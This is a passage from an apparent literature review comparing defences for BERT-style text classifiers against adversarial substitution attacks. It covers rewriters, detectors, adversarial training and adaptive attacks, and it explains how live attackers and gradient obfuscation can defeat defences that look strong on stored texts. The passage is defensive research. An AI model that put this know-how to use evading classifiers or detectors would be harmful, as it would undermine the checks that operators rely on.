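Embedding-space training does much better than augmentation, and FreeLB does not reduce clean accuracy. ATINTER still clearly beats embedding-space training against TextFooler, the attack it trained on. Against PWWS, the standard-sized rewriter and PGD both gain 9.5 points, and TAVAT gains more. On Rotten Tomatoes, PGD gains more than ATINTER against both TextBugger (13.9 points versus 8.4) and PWWS (10.9 versus 7.7). Whether rewriting beats retraining therefore depends largely on the attack and the training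 method.

PURE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, beats the standard-sized ATINTER against all three attacks. It isn't adversarial training in the strict sense, since it uses no adversarial texts or perturbations, but it does require retraining the classifier. PURE takes the matrix X of word vectors from BERT's last layer, finds the direction v₁ in which they vary most, and subtracts it:

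X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

Parameter-free attention then combines the remaining vectors into one sentence representation, and training proceeds as usual. Wang and colleagues reason that common words align with the dominant direction and give attackers a predictable way to fool the model. Removing that direction spreads the vectors more evenly.

Randomness also contributes to the result, because PURE uses a randomised approximation to calculate the dominant direction. When Wang and colleagues calculated it exactly, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, a dataset of paired sentences. They suspect that the unpredictable output makes it harder for an attack to find effective changes, as random refilling may do in some rewriting defences.

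The benefit may also be limited to models like BERT. With Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text, PURE raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1% and made no difference against PWWS.

Only the 3-billion-parameter version of ATINTER rivals PURE. It gains more than PURE against TextFooler and TextBugger and slightly less against PWWS, but it puts a model more than 20 times the size of BERT in front of the classifier, while PURE adds no parameters.

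Wang and colleagues also examined augmentation in more detail, adding up to four adversarial versions of each sentence to the SST-2 training set. Robustness generally improved as the set grew, but the gains levelled off at four to five times its original size, and augmentation never matched PURE. Augmentation may therefore help more than the figures from Gupta and colleagues suggest, but adding more of the same data won't make it as effective as PURE.

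### Longer reviews and stored texts

Shen and colleagues compared TextShield with ASCC and SEM, which both require retraining. SEM gives synonyms the same internal code, so swapping them makes no difference. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy on clean text, then on 1,000 stored TextFooler texts.

| Dataset | No defence | ASCC | SEM | TextShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.3 / 28.0 | 88.2 / 82.0 | 89.5 / 85.5 | 88.3 / 86.5 |
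| AG News | 94.6 / 45.5 | 90.1 / 87.6 | 94.1 / 88.5 | 94.0 / 89.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7 / 10.0 | 74.5 / 61.1 | 76.2 / 62.0 | 76.0 / 64.5 |

TextShield does best on adversarial text in every row, but SEM is close behind and has slightly better clean accuracy. With BERT, TextShield's lead over SEM averages about two points across all four attacks and three datasets, which is small enough that it could be due to chance in any one row. With a small convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, SEM does better than TextShield against both TextFooler and PWWS.

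TextShield also did best in a separate test with BERT-Attack, beating the next-best method by about three points on AG News and four on Yahoo! Answers. But for this test its detector had trained on texts from BERT-Attack, whereas in the main tests Shen and colleagues always left the attack being tested out of the training data. They included no results for plain adversarial training or FreeLB.

Testing on stored texts makes all these defences look stronger than they are. ASCC reaches 82.0% accuracy on the stored IMDB reviews, but in Bouri and Saoud's comparison, a BERT classifier trained with ASCC reaches only 19.4% when TextFooler attacks it on the same dataset. The settings may differ in other ways, but the live attack likely explains much of the gap. TextShield's 86.5% would probably fall in a live test too.

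The same comparison gives the best view of training methods on long reviews. The figures are percentages, with TextFooler as the attack.

| Defence for BERT on IMDB | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 |
| DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 |
| Text-CRS | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| Growth bound matrices | 92.1 | 90.6 |

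FreeLB++, a stronger version of FreeLB that Li and colleagues introduced along with their benchmark, raises accuracy under attack by 35 points and clean accuracy by one. On IMDB, RMLM's rewriting raised accuracy under attack from 1.8% to 39.7% with an unchanged classifier and to 54.7% with retraining, while GenFighter raised it from 8.8% to 61.8%. By these numbers, which come from separate papers, the best embedding-space training is in the same range as rewriting alone and somewhat below systems that rewrite and retrain. ATINTER has no published result on IMDB.

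### The claim for growth bound matrices

The last two rows of the table are far above the rest. Text-CRS is a certified defence that classifies many randomly altered versions of a text. The top result belongs to the method of Bouri and Saoud, which limits how strongly a model can react to any change in its input. A growth bound matrix M contains an upper limit for every partial derivative:

|∂F_i/∂x_j| ≤ M_ij for all inputs x

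If the input changes by δ, then output i can change by at most Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|. Training adds the sum of the matrix to the usual loss:

loss = (1 − β) × classification loss + β × Σ M_ij

The weight β sets the balance between accuracy and stability. Like PURE, this method needs no adversarial text.

If the result holds, it overturns the ranking. TextFooler would have fooled the classifier on only about 8 of the 460 or so reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, with no loss of clean accuracy. But there are reasons for caution. Bouri and Saoud derive their matrices for LSTMs, convolutional networks and a state space model called S4, but not for BERT's own layers. In their set-up, BERT supplies the word vectors, and one of these smaller networks classifies them. The bound therefore limits how much the smaller network reacts to a change in those vectors, but a single synonym can change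 the vectors for the whole sentence by an unknown amount. With S4, the same method reached only 52.6% under TextFooler. Bouri and Saoud also don't state in the main text which of the earlier defences they tested themselves and which figures they took from other papers.

Their paper also reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, which matches their LSTM's accuracy under the PSO attack. Under another attack, PWWS, the same LSTM scored 76.8%. Certified accuracy against all substitutions can't be higher than accuracy under an attack that uses some of them, so 84.3% appears to be an ordinary test result.

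Until another group repeats these experiments, PURE and FreeLB++ are more reliable evidence of what retraining can do. They are enough to show that ATINTER's advantage is mostly over the weakest form of adversarial training.

### Training time and delay

A retrained classifier usually needs no extra computation to run, while a defence that modifies text adds computation to every query or every flagged query. The table combines measurements from several papers and different hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful.

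| Defence | Cost before use | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.3 times normal training | Same as the plain classifier |
| FreeLB | 2.6 times normal training | Same as the plain classifier |
| DNE | 2.5 times normal training | 3 times the plain classifier |
| PURE | 1.2 times normal training | 1.1 times the plain classifier |
| SHIELD | Retraining the last layer | 22 ms |
| ATINTER | Attacking the whole training set, then training T5 | 95 ms |
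| TextShield | Generating attacks, then about an hour of detector training | 80–90 ms |
| EDIT | Generating attacks, then training a detector and a locator | 6.94 s on average |

Wang and colleagues measured the first four rows on MRPC, with five gradient steps for PGD and FreeLB. DNE takes longer at run time because it classifies several versions of each text. The detector accounts for about 60 milliseconds of TextShield's time. The corrector adds almost no time because it reuses values the detector already calculated.

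ATINTER takes 73 milliseconds longer per text than SHIELD, or about 20 extra hours for a million texts. EDIT converts only the texts it flags, but if it flagged 10% of that million, converting them at its average speed would take about eight days on one machine. Sabir and colleagues suggest that running several graphics processors in parallel would shorten this. Heavy traffic favours retraining, because the extra computation is finished before the classifier goes into use.

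A separate rewriter is more practical than adversarial training when the classifier changes often. An operator who replaces BERT with RoBERTa has to repeat adversarial training from the start, whereas Gupta and colleagues showed that the same rewriter can protect both. Rewriters transfer best within one kind of task, since one trained on film reviews helped little on MNLI. TextShield and EDIT are less portable, because their detectors depend on the internals of a particular classifier and would probably need retraining for a new one.

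### Attacks that were not in the training data

Both kinds of defence depend on the examples they were trained on. ATINTER gains 19 points against TextFooler on SST-2, but only about 9 against TextBugger and PWWS, and almost nothing against BAE. PGD gains between 7 and 10 points against each of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues tested. Its gains are smaller but more even, probably because perturbations in embedding space aren't specific to any one attack.

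ASCC and DNE may be more sensitive because they rely on a list of synonyms, and an attacker can use words that aren't on it. This could explain why BERT is more vulnerable to TextBugger, which misspells words, with DNE than with no defence. When Bouri and Saoud tested ASCC on small networks, limiting synonyms to eight close neighbours per word, accuracy stayed between 74% and 77% on IMDB. With BERT and TextFooler's default settings, it was 19.4%. The model and the attack both changed between these tests, so the synonym list is only one possible cause.

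Detectors have a similar limit. TextShield's detector reached F1 scores of 90% to 95% on AG News against word-level attacks it had not trained on. Its score fell to 85% against an attack that swaps characters for similar-looking ones, and to 77% to 81% against two attacks that restructure the sentence. Shen and colleagues observe that defences built to handle every type of attack tend to do worse against each type than specialised defences.

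Training on a wider range of attacks helps up to a point. Sabir and colleagues trained versions of EDIT's detector on zero to seven attacks. Performance improved with variety but levelled off after about four attacks, and adding a seventh made no clear difference. More examples of each attack also have a limited effect. TextShield improved until its detector had about 2,000 adversarial texts per class, but hardly improved after that.

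### Using both

An operator can both retrain the classifier and transform suspicious text. ADFAR and the full version of RMLM do this. In RMLM, rewriting the text made a retrained classifier more robust against TextFooler but not against BERT-Attack. Combining the two methods isn't necessarily better, since ATINTER usually beats ADFAR without changing the classifier.

Gupta and colleagues didn't test ATINTER with an adversarially trained classifier. ATINTER would probably still help, because it rewrites the text and already transfers between classifiers. But it was trained on attacks against an ordinary BERT, and attacks on an adversarially trained model may use different substitutions.

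Combining retraining with a detector is difficult in practice because the detector learns from successful attacks, which retraining makes rarer. TextShield uses 2,000 per class, or 4,000 for the two classes of IMDB. In the comparison by Bouri and Saoud, TextFooler fools an undefended BERT on 89% of the IMDB reviews that the model labels correctly, so collecting 4,000 successful attacks would take about 4,500 attempts. With FreeLB++, the rate falls to 51%, and the operator would need about 7,800 attempts. At the rate reported for growth bound matrices, the operator would need about 245,000, nearly ten times the number of reviews in the IMDB training set.

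## Do these defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

Most of the detection and conversion rates reported so far were measured on stored texts that an attack had produced against the undefended classifier. A live attacker can try many versions of a text against the defence itself and needs only one to get through. If a defence handles 90% of altered texts correctly and an attacker tries 20 versions, each with an independent 10% chance of success, at least one will work 88% of the time. Real versions resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but a score of 90% on stored texts doesn't mean that 90% of attacks fail.

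Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should also attempt an adaptive attack on its finished version. Few designers of text defences have done so.

### FGWS and RS&V under live attack

Wang and colleagues, who designed RS&V, ran five attacks on a small convolutional network that classifies AG News items. They first used stored texts, then repeated the attacks with access to both the detector and the classifier. The table gives the percentage of texts that ended with the right label. GA is a genetic attack, PSO searches with a simulated swarm, and HLA uses only the returned labels, not confidence values.

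| Attack | No defence | FGWS, stored | FGWS, live | RS&V, stored | RS&V, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 43.6 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| PSO | 36.4 | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 24.8 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| HLA | 41.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Average | 36.8 | 77.1 | 47.6 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

(The live results list 34.8% for the undefended network under TextFooler, where the stored results have 24.8%. One of the two is probably a misprint.)

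FGWS raised accuracy by 40 points on stored texts, but by only about 11 points when the attacks could query it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks easily found wordings that FGWS's fixed rule doesn't cover. RS&V lost only about one point.

The result for RS&V is encouraging but narrow. It covers one dataset and one small network, and the high scores for BERT all come from stored texts. The five attacks were standard ones run against a new target, and none was designed to get around the voting. HLA did 1.3 points worse with access to the detector than without it, so the live search gained nothing from the extra access. An attacker with that access could have submitted the stored texts instead, so 89.4% can't be the accuracy under the best possible attack.

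Wang and colleagues attribute RS&V's robustness to the random choice of synonyms, which makes it harder for an attack to find good substitutes. This explanation fits poorly with their other experiments. They introduced the vote to cancel out random variation, and accuracy was stable with ten or more copies, so an attacker should also get fairly consistent answers with 25. Voting over many versions may instead make the classifier itself more robust, which would be better for the operator. Separating the two effects would require testing a version of RS&V that votes without randomness.

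### What Gupta and colleagues left untested

Gupta and colleagues attacked ATINTER and the classifier together, but they did not explore attacks aimed at the rewriter. They expect such attacks to be difficult for two reasons. Attackers usually need a model's output scores, and the system does not expose the rewriter's scores. Gupta and colleagues also argue that a small change to a rewriter's input tends to cause a larger change in its output, which makes the result hard to control.

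Gupta and colleagues' own results weaken the first reason. The attacks used only the classifier's final confidence values, which already reflect whatever the rewriter did to the text, and TextFooler still succeeded on 76% of the SST-2 sentences it attempted. The rewriter's scores are also hidden only from people who have no copy of it, and they planned to publish their code. They recommend that anyone who wants to use ATINTER check carefully for attacks on the rewriter.

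### EDIT's adaptive test

Sabir and colleagues tested EDIT against what they describe as an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. They restricted TextFooler, PWWS and BAE to edits that kept the classifier's attention and gradient patterns close to those for the original text, and varied how close the patterns had to be. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on AG News and IMDB, and counted an attack as an overall success if its text fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

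The attacks' overall success rate was often below 14% and frequently fell to zero under the stricter limits. In one setting, TextFooler fooled RoBERTa on up to 92% of IMDB reviews, but the detector caught at least 89% of the adversarial texts, so overall success was about 10%. Texts that escaped the detector usually failed to change the label. Sabir and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose between changing the label and evading detection.

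However, the unrestricted attacks sometimes did better. Ordinary TextFooler reached an overall success rate of 36% against RoBERTa on AG News. Sabir and colleagues call such rates "marginally higher", but 36% is more than two and a half times 14%. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, and so would succeed at least 36% of the time in that setting. The restriction seems to have weakened the attacks more than it helped them evade the defence.

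The detection rate on IMDB supports this reading, because the detector would not have caught nearly nine in ten of the permitted edits if they had looked normal to it. EDIT's detector also uses word frequencies, which the restriction ignored. It is also unclear which detector Sabir and colleagues used in this experiment. They describe EDIT as comparing a text's attention and gradients with those of the original, but a deployed detector doesn't have access to the original, and the boosted-tree detector in the rest of the paper doesn't need it.

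The test also left out conversion and counted every detected text as a failed attack, whether or not EDIT could have restored its label. On AG News, conversion leaves about one flagged text in five with a wrong label, even when the attacker doesn't try to interfere with conversion. Sabir and colleagues argue that transforming the input disrupts an attacker's search, but acknowledge that their experiments used adversarial texts prepared offline. They leave live tests to future work, especially with attacks that rely on returned scores, which include TextFooler, PWWS and BAE.

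In another experiment, the attacker had less information and prepared AG News texts against a different model from the one EDIT protected. Of the BAE texts made for BERT, 42% also fooled RoBERTa, but only 6% did so without being caught. For BAE texts made for RoBERTa and used against BERT, the figures were 28% and 3%. For TextFooler and PWWS, overall success was between 1% and 4%. EDIT therefore looks much safer against an attacker who can't query the protected system than against one who can.

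(The BAE figures are puzzling, because the detector flagged only 49% of the texts made for BERT. If it had caught the same share of those that fooled RoBERTa, about 21% would have succeeded. The reported 6% requires it to have caught about 86% of them.)

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

RTD-Guard, the March 2026 detector with very high scores on stored texts, has a similar gap in its testing. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the classifier, but they tested the detector on a stored benchmark of attacks against an undefended BERT. They still describe it as "future-proof". Its central component is a model that anyone can download, so an operator can't count on keeping that component secret.

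A June 2026 survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed cites improvements from masking and refilling under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, all of which are older than the defence. Researchers rely on old attacks partly because many of them run their tests with the TextAttack toolkit. Wang and colleagues, who designed PURE, note that the toolkit's support for newer attacks is limited and stops at 2021.

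*RedHerring Attack* (2025) tests detectors against an unusual attack, designed to make them flag texts that the classifier still labels correctly so that people lose trust in the detector. A countermeasure in the same paper brought detection accuracy back up to as much as 80% but did not fully restore it. If a system transforms every text it flags, these false alarms could also lead it to mislabel texts it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

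### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Recognising that a text has been altered sounds easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is limited. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust up to distance ε on a clean input x with label y if

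f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is either y or "reject" for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Here d measures how far apart two inputs are. The detector may reject an altered input, but rejecting a clean one counts as an error. Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and gives the right label for every alteration up to ε/2.

For text, take d to be the number of changed words. Suppose a detector is robust to any four changes, and an attacker changes two words. The new classifier works like this:

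1. It runs the detector on the submitted text. If the detector accepts the text, the classifier returns the detector's label, which must be right.
2. If the detector rejects the text, the classifier searches all texts within two changes of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that text's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original text is only two changes away and the detector accepts it. Any text x′ that the search finds differs from the original in at most four words:

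d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 2 + 2 = 4

The detector is robust to four changes, so its label for x′ must be right. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε, though with lower clean accuracy.

For images, the search in step 2 is too slow to give a usable classifier, so Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Robust image classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of training data, and no one knows how to make up for this with more computation during classification. If a detector's results imply a classifier far more robust than any known one, either the detector is a breakthrough or the results are wrong.

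Of 14 published image detectors, 12 failed this check. One had a reported accuracy of 75% on a standard set of small photographs for changes up to a distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. One certified classifier reached 39% accuracy, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes twice as large.

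### What carries over to text

The proof of the main theorem requires only that distances obey the triangle inequality, the rule used in the calculation above. The number of changed words obeys it. But text attacks must also preserve meaning, and similarity of meaning doesn't follow this rule. "Decent" might pass as a substitute for "good", and "mediocre" for "decent", but "mediocre" is a poor substitute for "good".

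Measuring distance as the number of synonym swaps would restore the triangle inequality, but the detector would then also have to handle words swapped twice. Stored texts from ordinary attacks don't test this. The theorem therefore applies to text, but only to detectors with broader robustness than researchers normally measure.

The theorem also concerns the worst possible alteration, while published detection rates describe particular attacks. To compare the two, Tramèr treats the published rates as approximations and uses a rough bound:

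robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + classifier error)

For RTD-Guard on AG News with TextFooler, this gives 1 − (10% + 2.5% + 7.5%) = 80%. TextFooler changes roughly ten words in a news item of median length. If RTD-Guard performed this well against every attack of that size, there would have to be a classifier with 80% accuracy against any attack that changes about five words. Whether that is plausible depends on how well the best retrained classifiers withstand five changes.

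Conversion defences face a harder task than the detectors in the theorem because they return a label for nearly every text. This makes them classifiers in Tramèr's sense, so the easier standard for systems that may reject a text doesn't apply to them. EDIT resembles step 2 because it searches near a flagged text for one that its detector accepts. The theorem guarantees the right label only if the detector is robust to changes twice as large as the attacker's and the search covers every nearby text, whereas EDIT tries only a limited set of candidates.

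### Does hiding feedback protect the classifier?

Some defenders accept that adversarial texts still exist but argue that attackers can't find them, because transformation and randomness deprive attackers of useful feedback. Gupta and colleagues rely on this argument when they point to the rewriter's hidden scores, and the EDIT and RS&V papers rely on it when they describe how their systems disrupt an attacker's search.

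Image researchers had made the same argument. Attacks on images usually follow the classifier's gradients. A defence can make these gradients useless by transforming the image in steps that have no gradient, by adding randomness, or by running a long chain of calculations. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on these methods. They developed attacks that estimate usable gradients, which defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the defences under attack.

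| Defence | Designers' own test | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding images | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 |

The paper that introduced random resizing dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. PixelDefend most resembles the text defences because it uses a generative model to move a suspicious image back towards normal ones. Adding it to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more protection than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the results originally reported for it.

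These figures don't transfer directly to text. The attackers in these tests had full access to the classifier and the defence, while many text attackers see only confidence values. Words also can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. But an attack on text may likewise fail because its search method is poor, even though many adversarial texts exist. In text classification, for example, PURE lost most of its accuracy under attack on paired sentences once its calculation was no longer randomised.

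Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack still succeeds but takes ten seconds instead of one. Gupta and colleagues, however, use the number of queries as one of their measures of robustness. ATINTER raised TextFooler's average from 95 to 137 queries per SST-2 sentence but left BAE's at 60. Extra queries can matter to an operator who limits how many each user may send, but 137 is not many for an automated attack.

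Researchers can look for signs that a defence merely hides feedback. One warning sign for image defences is that an attacker with less access does better than one with more, much as HLA did against RS&V. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five commonly used signs don't capture every case, so a defence can show none of them and still fall to a stronger attack.

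Some defences that include rejection hold up better. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) combined adversarial training of an image classifier with an option to reject inputs whose predictions were inconsistent. They tested the method with strong adaptive attacks and penalised it for rejecting images with only slight changes, which the classifier might have labelled correctly. On the same set of small photographs, it reduced the total loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, including under attacks it had not seen in training.
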